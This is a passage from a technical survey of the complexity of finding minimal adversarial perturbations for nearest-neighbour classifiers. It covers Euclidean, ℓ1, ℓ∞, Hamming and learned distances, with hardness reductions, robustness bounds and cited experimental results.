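The classifier's distance determines the inequalities, and the perturbation norm affects only the quantity to be minimised. If the classifier still uses Euclidean distance but the perturbation is measured in ℓ∞, the task is to minimise a number v subject to the same inequalities and −v ≤ δₖ ≤ v for every feature k. For ℓ1, each feature has its own limit tₖ in place of v, and the sum of these limits is minimised. Both problems are linear programmes, so finding the minimum still takes polynomial time. The bisector bound also still holds, with the dual norm of x_j − x_i in its denominator.

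With the single inequality 3δ₁ − δ₂ ≥ 4, the minimum is 1 under ℓ∞, at (1, −1), and 4/3 under ℓ1, at (4/3, 0), so the straight line is optimal under ℓ1. With the third example added, (4/3, 0) is optimal under all three norms, because adding the two inequalities gives 6δ₁ ≥ 8, or δ₁ ≥ 4/3.

Voráček and Hein confirm that the problem also remains polynomial under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ when every feature must lie between 0 and 1, since this only adds linear inequalities. Such limits can make the minimum larger. If features cannot be negative, the perturbation (1.2, −0.4) is unavailable, and the minimum under ℓ2 rises from 1.265 to 1.333 even with only two stored examples. *Provably Robust Metric Learning* (2020) uses the same quadratic programmes for classifiers that use Mahalanobis distances, which are Euclidean after a linear transformation of the features.

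Under ℓ0, however, the problem is NP-hard even for a Euclidean classifier. The proof is a reduction from vertex cover, the problem of finding the smallest set of nodes in a graph that includes at least one end of every edge. The reduction uses one feature per node and takes z to be the origin. The stored examples are (1, …, 1), whose label differs from z's, and one example per edge, which has z's label, 0 at the two ends of the edge and 1 everywhere else. The inequality for an edge between nodes u and v is δᵤ + δᵥ ≥ 1. Every permitted perturbation must therefore change at least one end of each edge, and raising the nodes of a cover by 1 is enough, so the minimum number of features to change equals the size of the smallest cover.

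Under ℓ1, raising features by ½ can make the perturbation smaller, just as half-selecting sets did in the set cover proof for ReLU networks, and linear programming can find these smaller perturbations. Under ℓ0, raising features by ½ doesn't make the perturbation smaller, because a small change to a feature counts as much as a large one.

### One convex cell per stored example

Yang and colleagues generalised the method to any classifier that divides the input space into s convex polyhedra, each described by at most m linear inequalities, and gives each polyhedron a single label. Solving one convex programme per polyhedron finds the minimum perturbation under ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞, and the total running time is s times a polynomial in m and d. All the classifiers discussed so far have this form but differ in the number of polyhedra.

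| Classifier | Number of convex pieces |
|---|---|
| 1-NN with n stored examples | n |
| One decision tree with L leaves | L |
| Ensemble of T trees with L leaves each | up to Lᵀ |
| ReLU network with N units | up to 2ᴺ on/off patterns, each divided by label |

Finding the nearest point in a single piece of the input space is easy for each of these classifiers, but the number of pieces grows differently. Each new example in a 1-NN classifier adds d numbers to the description and one cell to the input space, so the number of cells never exceeds the length of the description. Each new unit in a network adds a row of weights and may double the number of pieces, so a network with a short description can have exponentially many pieces, as can a tree ensemble.

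One can test this explanation by keeping the cells but shortening their description. Suppose a 1-NN classifier's stored points are all 2ⁿ corners of a cube, described by a 3-SAT formula instead of an explicit list. A corner has the label B if it satisfies the formula and A otherwise. Computing a label is still fast, since rounding each feature to 0 or 1 gives the nearest corner and the formula gives its label. But deciding whether any input has the label B is now 3-SAT. The cells are still convex, and the problem has become hard only because they are no longer listed explicitly.

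The explanation also fits the easy cases among networks and trees. A network without ReLU units has one piece per label, and a fixed number of ReLU units or trees keeps the number of pieces polynomial. Having few convex pieces is sufficient for an easy problem, but not necessary. An ensemble of decision stumps that test 100 different features has 2¹⁰⁰ pieces, but its minimum under ℓ∞ is easy to compute because each feature can be treated separately. Few convex pieces are not sufficient under ℓ0, though, because the problem is hard in the vertex cover construction, where only one cell has a different label.

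### A nearest-neighbour classifier as a ReLU network

A ReLU network can compute any two-label Euclidean 1-NN classifier exactly, which is an obvious objection to contrasting 1-NN with ReLU networks. Voráček and Hein write the classifier's decision as the difference between two minima, the distance to the nearest example with z's label and the distance to the nearest example without it. Squaring the distances does not change which is smaller. The squared distance from an input x to a stored example xᵢ is ‖x‖² − 2xᵢ · x + ‖xᵢ‖², and we can drop ‖x‖² because it is the same for every example. The remaining expression is affine in x. Three ReLU units can compute the smaller of two numbers, so about 3n units in successive layers can find both minima.

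For the three stored points of the earlier example, the difference is

8 − 6x₁ + 2·ReLU(x₂) + 2·ReLU(−x₂),

and the input keeps its label as long as this is positive. At the origin it is 8, at (1.2, −0.4) it is still 1.6, and at (4/3, 0) it reaches 0. If finding minimum perturbations for ReLU networks is NP-hard, and this classifier is a ReLU network, it may seem that 1-NN has to be hard as well.

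The problem is NP-hard for ReLU networks in general, but this does not make it hard for the particular networks that this translation produces. To show that it is hard for 1-NN, one would have to reduce in the other direction, by translating the networks that encode 3-SAT formulas into 1-NN classifiers of polynomial size.

That is impossible in general, because the networks can have too many separate regions. A formula with 100 variables and the single clause a ∨ b ∨ c has 7 · 2⁹⁷ satisfying assignments, more than 10³⁰. The network built from clause terms and tents, with the layer that clips its inputs to the cube, gives the label B around each corresponding corner. These regions do not touch, because on any path between two corners some coordinate passes through ½, where its tent alone raises the output to the threshold. In a 1-NN classifier every separate region contains at least one stored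 example, so copying this network of a few hundred units would take more than 10³⁰ examples.

The rewritten network shows that the polynomial-time algorithm depends on how the classifier is presented. Given the stored examples, there are n cells to check, whereas a general verifier given only the network starts with about 3n units and must establish that most of their on/off patterns never occur.

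### Easy to analyse and still fragile

A fast algorithm for finding the minimum perturbation does not imply that the minimum is large. If the two closest stored examples with different labels are 0.02 apart, the minimum at each of them is 0.01, and the algorithm correctly returns this value. Noisy or overlapping data contain many close pairs with different labels.

Yang and colleagues therefore remove as few training examples as possible until any two with different labels are at least 2r apart. The bound of half the difference of the distances then guarantees a minimum perturbation of at least r for every remaining example, but not for new inputs. On nine two-label datasets, this multiplied the average minimum perturbation for correctly classified test inputs by between 1.19 and 4.69. Adding adversarial examples to the training data, a standard defence for neural networks, reduced that average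 on eight of the nine. Finding the smallest set of examples to remove takes polynomial time for two labels but is NP-hard for three or more, for which Yang and colleagues suggest a greedy approximation.

How much removing training examples can improve robustness depends on the data. *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* proves that 1-NN is robust in a setting where every point's label is certain. Where the classes overlap, removing examples improves robustness partly by giving up accuracy on inputs whose labels are uncertain.

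## 1-nearest-neighbour with other distances or binary inputs: where hardness returns

The algorithm of Wang and colleagues works because a cancellation specific to Euclidean distance turns every distance comparison into a linear inequality. To study the problem without this cancellation, we have to vary the classifier's distance as well as the perturbation norm.

Barceló and colleagues use the same distance to find the nearest neighbour and to measure the perturbation. Voráček and Hein let the two differ and classify all nine combinations of ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ for features between 0 and 1. The table also covers ℓ0, binary inputs and the other ℓp distances, which are based on sums of p-th powers.

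| Classifier's distance | ℓ0 norm | ℓ1 norm | ℓ2 norm | ℓ∞ norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete | polynomial |
| ℓ2 (Euclidean) | NP-complete | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| ℓp, 2 < p < ∞ | NP-hard | not settled | not settled | not settled |
| ℓ∞ | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Hamming, binary inputs | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete | trivial |

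"Not settled" means that Barceló and colleagues leave these distances to future work and Voráček and Hein do not classify them.

Neither paper treats ℓ0 for real-valued inputs, but the vertex cover construction from the Euclidean case works for every finite p. The example for an edge differs from (1, …, 1) only at the two ends of the edge, so only those two features matter when we compare p-th powers of the distances. If both stay at 0, the edge's example is nearer, and if one rises to 1, the distances are equal. The smallest number of features that must change is therefore again the size of the smallest vertex cover.

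### A bisector with corners

Under Euclidean distance, the bisector of the points (0, 0) and (2, 1) is a straight line. Under ℓ1 it has three pieces: the vertical line x₁ = 1.5 for x₂ ≤ 0, the diagonal x₁ + x₂ = 1.5 for 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1, and the vertical line x₁ = 0.5 for x₂ ≥ 1.

The region on either side of such a bisector need not be convex. The points (0.5, 1) and (1.5, −1) are each equally far from the stored points (0, 0) and (2, 1), but their midpoint (1, 0) is at distance 1 from (0, 0) and 2 from (2, 1). A solver that looks for the nearest point of a cell can therefore get stuck at a local minimum, which could not happen with Euclidean cells.

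Each ℓ1 cell is still a union of convex pieces. The n stored values of a feature divide its axis into at most n + 1 stretches. If we know which stretch each feature lies in, every ℓ1 distance is linear in the features, and a linear or convex quadratic programme finds the nearest point within those stretches. The list of stretches is a short certificate, which puts the decision version in NP. Trying every combination of stretches takes polynomial time when the number of features d is fixed, but there may be (n + 1)^d combinations.

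### Two stored examples and a knapsack

Barceló and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete when the classifier's distance and the perturbation's norm are both ℓ1, even with two stored examples. Under Euclidean distance, two examples define a single linear inequality, so a formula gives the smallest perturbation.

Their reduction starts from a version of the knapsack problem with whole-number weights wᵢ and values vᵢ, which asks whether some items with a total weight of at most W make up at least half of the total value. The reduction gives each item one feature and uses the origin as the input. It stores an example g with coordinates wᵢ and an example h with coordinates wᵢ − γvᵢ, where γ is 1 divided by twice the largest value. The origin is nearer to h than to g. The question becomes whether an ℓ1 perturbation of size at most W can bring the input at least as near to g as to h.

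Suppose the weights are 3, 4 and 5 and the values are 2, 3 and 3. Half of the total value is 4, which any two items reach but no single item does. Then γ is 1/6, g is (3, 4, 5) and h is (8/3, 7/2, 9/2).

| Input | Size of the change | Distance to h | Distance to g |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 10.67 | 12 |
| (8/3, 0, 0) | 2.67 | 8 | 9.33 |
| (3, 0, 0) | 3 | 8.33 | 9 |
| (3, 23/6, 0) | 6.83 | 5.17 | 5.17 |
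| (3, 4, 0) | 7 | 5.33 | 5 |

Raising the first feature from 0 to 8/3 doesn't help the attacker, because it brings the input nearer to both examples by the same amount. Only the last third of a unit helps, from 8/3 to 3, because it moves the input away from h and towards g. The attacker must therefore raise any feature by almost its full weight before the change helps, and has to choose which features to raise. Raising the first two by their full weights takes a perturbation of size 7, so a radius of 7 is enough. The exact minimum is 41/6, or about 6.83, so a radius of 6 is too small.

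The exact minimum is slightly below 7 because the second feature can stop a little early. Barceló and colleagues show that such partial moves never change the answer to the knapsack question. If two features have stopped partway between h and g, one can be lowered and the other raised at the same rate, without affecting the size of the perturbation or the comparison, until one of them reaches the upper end, or reaches the lower end and can drop to 0. Repeating this leaves at most one partial feature. Raising that feature to its full weight adds less than 1 to the total. The new total is a whole number, so if the old total was at most W, the new one is too.

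Voráček and Hein had published a similar reduction four years earlier. They add two features that allow any target value, not just half of the total. They also cover the ℓ2 norm and every other finite p-norm by using roots of the weights as coordinates, although this requires rounding the roots to finitely many digits.

Simple lower bounds can be very loose under ℓ1. The triangle inequality still gives a lower bound of half the difference between the two distances, but in the example this is (12 − 10.67)/2, or about 0.67, a tenth of the true minimum. The stronger bisector bound is no longer easy to compute, because the reduction proves that finding the distance to even a single ℓ1 bisector is hard.

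### Hardness without large numbers

With two stored examples, the ℓ1 classifier closely resembles an ensemble of decision stumps, because its decision is a sum of single-feature functions, each with a short ramp where a stump has a step. Finding the smallest adversarial perturbation also has the same complexity as it does for stumps. It is a knapsack problem when the perturbation is measured in ℓ1 or ℓ2, but easy in ℓ∞ and, with only two examples, in ℓ0.

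The proof also has the same weakness, because knapsack is hard only when its numbers have many digits. When all coordinates are fairly small whole numbers, such as pixel values from 0 to 255, a table like the one for stumps solves the two-example problem, so the theorem alone is little evidence of hardness for images.

With many stored examples, however, keeping the numbers small does not make the problem easy. Given a graph with n nodes, let γ = 1/n. The input is the origin, with one feature per node, and (1, …, 1) is stored with a different label. Each edge has a stored example with the input's label, whose features are 1 − γ at the two ends of the edge and 1 elsewhere. Each end contributes −γ to the distance to the edge's example minus the distance to (1, …, 1) while its feature is at most 1 − γ. The contribution then rises to +γ at 1 and stays there. The edge's example stops being strictly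 closer than (1, …, 1) when the two contributions add up to at least 0, which requires at least one end to have reached 1 − γ/2.

The features that have reached this value therefore form a vertex cover. If the smallest cover has c nodes, any successful ℓ1 perturbation has size at least c(1 − γ/2), which is more than c − ½. Raising the features for that cover's nodes to 1 gives a successful perturbation of size c. Rounding up the minimum ℓ1 size therefore gives c, as does rounding up the squared minimum under ℓ2. All the coordinates become whole numbers no larger than n when multiplied by n, so the hardness does not depend on large numbers.

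### One radius for every feature

Attacking the ℓ1 classifier becomes easy again when the perturbation is measured in ℓ∞. As with decision stumps, the attacker can then change every coordinate by the full allowed amount, so there is no need to choose which ones to change.

Voráček and Hein show that only one point needs checking for each stored example x_j with a different label. This point is reached by moving every feature of the input by r towards its value in x_j, or all the way if that value is less than r away. For a single feature with value x, let a be a rival example's value and b be x_j's value. Moving x towards b never reduces the difference |x − a| − |x − b|, whatever the value of a. If b lies between a and x, the difference is already at its maximum and stays there. The same point is therefore the best possible one against all rivals at once.

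In the knapsack example, the first feature stops at 3 and the other two keep rising together. The distances to g and h become equal at (3, 23/6, 23/6), so the minimum under ℓ∞ is 23/6, or about 3.83. In general, one can sort the values of r at which some feature reaches a stored value and search among them, which takes on the order of d log d steps for each pair of examples.

This combination has a fast algorithm even though it has many non-convex cells. Euclidean distance with the ℓ∞ norm is also easy, but there the best point may differ from one rival to the next, so the algorithm has to balance them with a linear programme.

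### When only the largest difference counts

An ℓ∞ classifier measures distance by the largest difference in any one feature. With one stored example per label, finding the smallest adversarial perturbation is easy under all three of Voráček and Hein's norms. When the perturbation is measured in ℓ1, for example, the attacker never has to change more than one feature. The distance to the rival depends on a single feature, so applying the whole budget to that feature raises this distance by as much as the budget could raise the distance to x_j.

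Several rivals may each need a different feature, however, and this is enough to encode 3-SAT. Voráček and Hein use one feature per variable, plus one more, and let every feature of the input range from 0 to 1. They store one example with label B, (0, …, 0, 3), and one with label A for each clause. The example for a clause has −1 for every variable in the clause, 2 for every negated variable and 0 elsewhere. For the formula used earlier,

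(a ∨ b ∨ c) ∧ (¬a ∨ b ∨ ¬c) ∧ (¬b ∨ c ∨ d),

the A examples are (−1, −1, −1, 0, 0), (2, −1, 2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, −1, −1, 0).

Every permitted input is at distance at least 2 from B and at most 2 from each A example. B can therefore at best tie for nearest, and only if the last feature is 1 and every A example is at distance exactly 2. An A example is at distance 2 when its clause is true, meaning that some unnegated variable in it is 1 or some negated variable is 0. The satisfying assignment b = c = 1, a = d = 0 gives the input (0, 1, 1, 0, 1), which is at distance 2 from all four stored examples. Fractional values don't help, because a feature at ½ contributes a difference of only 1.5. The construction also doesn't depend on ties. If we replace the 3 with 2.9, B is strictly nearest at satisfying assignments, and each clause needs an unnegated variable that is at least 0.9 or a negated one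 that is at most 0.1.

This makes it hard even to decide whether any permitted input has the label B. That is normally trivial for 1-NN, but here B itself is not a permitted input, because its last coordinate is 3. Voráček and Hein study prototypes that training can place anywhere, whereas the stored examples of an ordinary 1-NN classifier are inputs themselves.

The minimisation remains hard without this peculiarity. For the ℓ∞ norm, we can drop the limits on the features, start at (½, …, ½) and ask whether an adversarial input exists within radius ½. The permitted perturbed inputs then fill the same cube as before, so one exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable. B is now a legitimate input with a different label, but it lies outside the radius.

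For the other norms we can use vertex cover again, with features between 0 and 1. A graph with n nodes gets one feature per node and 6n extra features, all starting at 0. The example with label B has ½ at the nodes and 0.9 at the extra features. Each edge has an A example with 0 at its two ends and ½ everywhere else. As long as one extra feature stays at 0, the distance to B is at least 0.9, and a point can be that far from an A example only if one end of its edge is raised to 0.9. Under ℓ0 and ℓ1, moving all 6n extra features adds more to the perturbation than it saves, so the minimum is c under ℓ0 and 0.9c under ℓ1, where c is the size of the smallest cover. Under ℓ2, moving them slightly does make the perturbation smaller, but the minimum still grows with c, so we can still recover c from it.

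Voráček and Hein obtained good bounds on the robustness of a trained ℓ∞ classifier, even though the exact minimum perturbation is hard to compute in general. They could still use the bisector bound because the distance to a single ℓ∞ bisector is easy to compute. Their classifier reached 94.69 per cent accuracy on MNIST. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, they proved that 78.68 per cent of test digits were both correctly classified and robust, while 78.86 per cent were still correctly classified under the attacks they tried. The exact robust accuracy is therefore known to within 0.2 percentage points.

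### Inputs that must stay binary

Some inputs consist of binary features, such as whether a file contains a certain instruction, and a perturbed input must also be binary. The usual distance is the Hamming distance, the number of features in which two inputs differ. Barceló and colleagues give an example with black-and-white images of digits, where changing 13 of the 784 pixels changes a 1-NN classifier's output from 4 to 9.

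For 0/1 vectors, the Hamming distance equals the squared Euclidean distance, so both distances pick the same nearest examples. The comparisons are therefore the same linear inequalities as before, but the solution must now be a 0/1 vector.

A triangle graph illustrates the effect of requiring binary inputs. The input is (0, 0, 0), and the stored example (1, 1, 1) has a different label. Three more stored examples, (0, 0, 1), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), one for each edge, have the input's label. The perturbation δ must satisfy δ₁ + δ₂ ≥ 1, δ₂ + δ₃ ≥ 1 and δ₁ + δ₃ ≥ 1. If the altered input may be real-valued, the shortest perturbation is (½, ½, ½), with Euclidean length 0.87, and a quadratic programme finds it. If the input must stay binary, two features must flip, because the triangle's smallest vertex cover has two vertices. With the same classifier and stored examples, the minimum is therefore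 easy to find over real inputs, but the decision problem is NP-complete over binary ones. The binary problem is equally hard under ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2, because flipping k features has size k under ℓ0 and ℓ1 and √k under ℓ2. It is trivial under ℓ∞, where every nonzero change has size 1.

In this example, flipping the first two features only produces a tie. Barceló and colleagues prove hardness for the case where ties go to the original label, using a puzzle on a table of zeros and ones. The task is to flip at most ℓ columns, exchanging their zeros and ones, so that every row ends up with fewer ones than the number of flipped columns. To encode a graph, the table has a column for each vertex and a row for each edge, with ones in the columns for its two endpoints, plus a last column of ones. Flipping the last column and the columns of a smallest vertex cover solves the puzzle with the fewest flips.

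The path with nodes 1, 2 and 3 and edges {1, 2} and {2, 3} gives the rows (1, 1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 1). Flipping columns 2 and 4 leaves each row with fewer than two 1s. The corresponding 1-NN problem appends a 0 to each row and stores the results as positive examples, with (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) as the only negative example and (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) as the starting input. This input is at distance 2 from both positive examples and 4 from the negative one. Flipping features 2 and 4 gives (1, 0, 1, 0, 1), at distance 4 from both positive examples and 2 from the negative one. A single flip achieves at most a tie, so the minimum is 2 flips, one more than the size of the smallest cover.

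This translation works for tables that come from graphs, which is enough to prove the theorem for 1-NN. The published proof claims that it works for every table, but there are exceptions. For the single row (1, 1, 0, 0) and one permitted flip, the puzzle has no solution, but flipping the first feature changes the label. The puzzle requires each row to end up with fewer ones than there are flipped columns, while the 1-NN problem also allows the two numbers to be equal. They are never equal in a table that comes from a graph, because each row starts with exactly three ones and every flip changes that number by one, so an even number of flips leaves an odd number of ones and an odd number of flips leaves an even number.

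### How well the binary minimum can be approximated

Only the minimisation is hard here. For binary inputs, the nearest stored example with a different label gives a crude approximation. The minimum is at least one flip and this example is at most d flips away, so its distance is at most d times the minimum.

A much better factor is possible. For a fixed stored example x_j with a different label and a rival x_i, the only useful flips are in features where the input agrees with x_i but not with x_j. Each such flip narrows the gap between the two distances by 2. Every rival thus has a list of useful features and a required number of flips from that list, and the task is to meet all the requirements with as few flips as possible. With a single rival, the answer is just the required number of flips, so the problem is easy with two stored examples, whereas it was hard for real-valued inputs under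 ℓ1.

With many rivals, finding the fewest flips is a covering problem. A greedy algorithm repeatedly flips the feature that appears on the most lists with unmet requirements. For n rivals, it is known to use at most 1 + ln n times the smallest possible number of flips. Running it for every x_j and keeping the solution with the fewest flips gives the same guarantee for the minimum perturbation.

This is close to the best possible factor, because the set cover problem also translates into binary 1-NN. Use one feature for each set and one rival for each element. On these features, the input is all zeros and x_j is all ones, as in the triangle, while each rival has 0 for the sets that contain its element and 1 for the others. If an element belongs to only one set, we must choose that set, so we can remove the element first. For an element that belongs to s sets, add s − 2 features that are 1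 in its rival and 0 in both x_j and the input, which moves the rival farther from the input. Each rival then requires just one flip among the sets that contain its element, so the minimum perturbation is the smallest set cover. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor noticeably below ln n.

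## More neighbours, learned distances and learned features

Practitioners often use several neighbours so that one mislabelled example cannot decide a label alone. A k-NN classifier gives an input the majority label of its k nearest stored examples, where k is usually odd to avoid ties. Under Euclidean distance, the polynomial-time algorithm for 1-NN extends to any fixed k, but its running time grows so quickly with k that it is barely usable even at k = 3.

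### Winners and tolerated opponents

With two labels and k = 3, a perturbed input changes its label when at least two of its three nearest examples have the other label. Two such examples, the "winners", must be at least as near as every example with the original label, except for at most one, the "tolerated opponent". Barceló and colleagues use the general version, with (k + 1)/2 winners and at most (k − 1)/2 tolerated opponents. For a given choice of winners and tolerated opponents, each remaining comparison is the same linear inequality as for 1-NN, so one convex quadratic programme finds the shortest perturbation. Tolerating another opponent only removes inequalities, so it is enough to try the choices with exactly (k − 1)/2 tolerated opponents.

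Suppose the examples lie on a line, with label A at −1, 0 and 1 and label B at 4 and 6, and the input is 0. For 3-NN to output B, both 4 and 6 must be among the three nearest examples, which leaves room for only one A example. If that example is 1, the input must move to 3, where 6 is as near as 0. If it is −1 or 0, the input must move to 3.5, where 6 is as near as 1. The smallest perturbation is therefore 3. For 1-NN it would be 2.5, because the input only has to reach the midpoint between 1 and 4.

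Some choices of winners are impossible. Suppose the winners are at 0 and 10 and two opponents remain at 4 and 6. A point would have to lie at or below 2 to be at least as close to the first winner as to either opponent, and at or above 8 for the same to hold for the second winner. This cannot happen with 1-NN, because every stored example lies in its own cell. There may also be labels that no point can receive. If only one stored example has the label B, then B can never win a vote among three.

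With 1,000 examples of each label and k = 3, there are 499,500 pairs of winners and 1,000 possible opponents to tolerate for each pair. That makes about 5 × 10⁸ quadratic programmes, each with 1,998 inequalities. At a millisecond per programme, a single input would take nearly six days. For k = 5 there are 8.3 × 10¹³ programmes, which would take more than 2,600 years. For n stored examples, the number of programmes is at most n^k, which is polynomial in n for any fixed k but exponential in k.

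Yang and colleagues instead count one polyhedron for each set of k examples that could be the k nearest. For the same data and k = 3, this gives 1.33 × 10⁹ sets, half of which have the other label. Each polyhedron has 5,991 inequalities. The method of Barceló and colleagues needs fewer programmes because it does not specify which example comes third.

The finer division has an advantage when there are more than two labels, because each piece still has a single label. *Provably Robust Metric Learning* points out that counting winners is no longer enough in this case. If the five nearest examples have the labels A, A, B, C and D, three of them are not A, but A still has the most votes. The programmes for winners and opponents then give only a lower bound on the minimum perturbation.

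### Cliques and the exponent k

The exponent k is probably unavoidable. Barceló and colleagues prove that the decision version is NP-complete when k is part of the input. They also prove that it is W[1]-hard in k, so an algorithm whose running time is polynomial apart from a factor that depends only on k is very unlikely to exist.

The reduction starts from a graph in which every node has d neighbours, and asks whether the graph contains a clique of k nodes. Each of the n nodes becomes a vector of zeros and ones, with one block of n coordinates for every node in the graph. The vector for node u has a 1 for each of u's neighbours in u's own block, and a single 1, at u's position, in every other block. If u and v are neighbours, their vectors share a 1 in each of the blocks for u and v; otherwise they share none. Extra coordinates, equal to 1 in all these vectors, place every point at the same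 distance α from the origin. Two neighbours are also at distance α from each other, while two nodes without an edge between them are at a larger distance β, where α² = 2(n + d − 3) and β² = α² + 4.

These points have the label B, and k copies of the origin are stored with the label A. The classifier is (2k − 1)-NN, so a label needs k votes for a majority. The input is the origin, which gets the label A from its k copies. A perturbed input y gets the label B when k node points x₁, …, x_k are at least as near to y as the origin is, which means that y · xᵢ ≥ α²/2 for each of them.

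If the k nodes form a clique, their points and the origin are all at distance α from one another. They form a regular simplex, the shape that generalises the equilateral triangle and the regular tetrahedron. Its centre, (x₁ + … + x_k)/(k + 1), is equally far from all its corners, so it satisfies the k inequalities, and its distance from the origin is

α√(k/(2(k + 1))).

No shorter perturbation works. If s is the sum of the k points, adding the inequalities gives y · s ≥ kα²/2, so the length of y is at least kα²/(2‖s‖). For a clique, this bound equals the distance to the centre. When an edge is missing, the angle between the two points at its ends is larger, which lowers ‖s‖² by 4 and raises the required distance.

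Two separate triangles and a hexagon make a good comparison because both graphs have six nodes with two neighbours each. Both have α² = 10 and β² = 14. For k = 3, the classifier is 5-NN on the six node points and three copies of the origin.

| Graph | Best three nodes | Missing edges | Minimum perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two triangles | one triangle | 0 | √3.75 ≈ 1.936 |
| Hexagon | three consecutive nodes | 1 | √4.0625 ≈ 2.016 |

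Asking whether a perturbation of size at most 1.936 changes the label is therefore the same as asking whether the graph contains a triangle.

Barceló and colleagues repeat every coordinate to make the radius a rational number. In the example, 60 repetitions turn √3.75 into 15. To avoid storing the origin k times, they replace all but one copy with distinct points extremely close to it. These points are still at distance α from every node point, because a shift along new coordinates balances their tiny shift towards the node points.

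The proof needs many features, more than the square of the number of nodes in the graph, but unlike the knapsack reductions it does not need numbers with many digits. When the number of features is fixed, the problem can be solved in polynomial time for every k. The roughly n²/2 bisectors between pairs of n stored examples divide a space with d features into at most about n^(2d) pieces. Within each piece, the order of the examples by distance does not change, so the label is constant.

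A larger k does not make the problem easier for the distances where it is already hard. For a classifier that uses ℓ1 distance, Barceló and colleagues extend their knapsack reduction from k = 1 to every odd k by storing k − 1 extra examples close to the input, half with each label, and moving the two original examples far away along a new coordinate. The votes of the extra examples always cancel, so the nearer of the two original examples decides the label.

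### Bounds for larger k

Wang and colleagues extend their bisector bound to k-NN, again without solving any quadratic programmes. Let Cᵢⱼ be the distance from the input to the bisector between xᵢ, an example with the input's label, and xⱼ, an example with a different label, or 0 if the input is already on xⱼ's side. For k = 3, the prediction changes only if at least two of the three nearest neighbours have a different label. Each such neighbour xⱼ must be closer to the perturbed input than all but at most one of the xᵢ, so the perturbation is at least as long as the second-largest Cᵢⱼ for that j. The perturbation must be long enough for two such neighbours, so the second-smallest of these values over all j is a lower bound.

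In the example on the line, the distances to the three bisectors are 1.5, 2 and 2.5 for the winner at 4, and 2.5, 3 and 3.5 for the winner at 6. The second-largest distances are 2 and 3. The bound is 3, which equals the true minimum. For general k, "second" becomes "(k + 1)/2-th", and the running time does not grow with k.

The bound can be loose because it is computed from each bisector separately, and the tolerated opponents can differ from one winner to another. In the clique construction, every bisector between the origin and a node point is at distance α/2. The bound is therefore 1.58 for both the triangles and the hexagon, so it does not distinguish them. Unless P = NP, any polynomial-time bound must fail in this way on some graphs, because an exact one could be used to find cliques.

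Wang and colleagues compute upper bounds with a greedy attack. It first chooses a group of winners and solves the programme without tolerating any opponents. It then tolerates opponents whose inequalities were binding and solves the programme again. In the example on the line, the first solution is 3.5, and only the inequality for the opponent at 1 is binding. Tolerating that opponent gives a solution of 3.

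They tested the bounds on 100 correctly classified MNIST images of the digits 0 and 8. The table gives average ℓ2 sizes.

| k | Lower bound | Greedy attack | Straight towards nearby winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.268 | 2.494 | 2.894 |
| 3 | 2.230 | 3.089 | 3.718 |
| 5 | 2.201 | 3.417 | 3.903 |
| 7 | 2.193 | 3.636 | 4.085 |
| 9 | 2.183 | 3.786 | 4.173 |

Wang and colleagues call both bounds tight. That is fair for k = 1, where the greedy attack's perturbation is 10 per cent larger than the lower bound, but for k = 9 it is 73 per cent larger. As k grows, the lower bound hardly changes, while the attack needs larger perturbations. The true minimum may be rising, or the attack may be getting worse, and the table doesn't show which.

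The same uncertainty appears on the full set of ten digits in *Provably Robust Metric Learning*. For 1-NN, the exact algorithm shows that 52.1 per cent of the test digits are either already misclassified or can be misclassified with an ℓ2 perturbation of size 1.5. For 11-NN, the figure is between 15.5 per cent, reached by an attack that observes only the classifier's labels, and 61.8 per cent, the maximum consistent with the lower bound. Because the 1-NN figure falls within this range, the results don't show whether the larger vote makes the classifier more robust.

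### Searching outwards through higher-order Voronoi cells

Listing every set of k training examples is wasteful, because many sets cannot be the k nearest neighbours of any point and many others are far from the input. For 2,000 examples on a line, only the 1,998 consecutive triples can be the three nearest neighbours of some point. *Adversarial Examples for k-Nearest Neighbor Classifiers Based on Higher-Order Voronoi Diagrams* (2020) presents GeoAdEx, an algorithm that searches outwards from the input.

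An order-k Voronoi cell contains the points with the same k nearest examples, so the classifier gives them all the same label. Crossing a wall into the next cell replaces one of the k examples. GeoAdEx keeps a list of the walls of every cell it has visited, sorted by distance from the input, and repeatedly takes the nearest one. If the cell behind it has a different label from the input, the distance to the wall is the size of the minimum perturbation. Otherwise, GeoAdEx adds the new cell's walls to the list. Because it takes walls in order of distance, if it stops early, the distance to the last wall is a lower bound on that size.

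On the line with k = 3, the input 0 starts in the cell whose three nearest examples are at −1, 0 and 1. At the first wall, 1.5, the example at 4 replaces the one at −1. Label A still has two of the three votes, so the search continues to the wall at 3, where the example at 6 replaces the one at 0 and the label changes to B. GeoAdEx finds the smallest perturbation after crossing two walls.

With many features, a cell can have so many walls that even this search is slow. One theorem narrows the candidates by showing that a new example can enter the group of k only if its ordinary Voronoi cell touches that of an example already in the group. In the experiments, GeoAdEx also limits how many of these neighbours it examines and spends at most 100 seconds on each input. With these limits, it may miss a nearby cell, so it no longer guarantees the minimum. When time runs out, it returns a perturbation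 that a faster attack found at the start.

For k = 3, 5 and 7, these approximate searches found perturbations up to 25 per cent smaller on average than those of earlier attacks. They were usually slower, taking between 2 and 24 times as long as the attack of Wang and colleagues on the seven datasets. One of the earlier attacks, by Yang and colleagues, is fast but examines only cells that contain a nearby stored example with a different label, so it cannot find a closer cell without such an example, however long it runs.

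### Learned linear distances

The Euclidean distance gives every feature the same weight, which is often a poor choice. Metric learning uses the training data to find a better distance, most commonly a Mahalanobis distance, which compares points by

d_M(x, x′) = (x − x′)ᵀM(x − x′)

for a learned matrix M that never makes this expression negative. The classifier now uses the learned distance, but we still measure the perturbation by its ordinary Euclidean length.

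As *Provably Robust Metric Learning* shows, the constraints stay linear. If we expand the distances from z + δ to xⱼ and xᵢ, both contain the term δᵀMδ, which cancels just as ‖δ‖² did for the Euclidean distance. The condition that z + δ is at least as near to xⱼ as to xᵢ becomes

(xⱼ − xᵢ)ᵀMδ ≥ ½ (d_M(z, xⱼ) − d_M(z, xᵢ)).

The exact algorithm for 1-NN therefore still works, and the methods for k-NN also carry over, including the fast lower bound.

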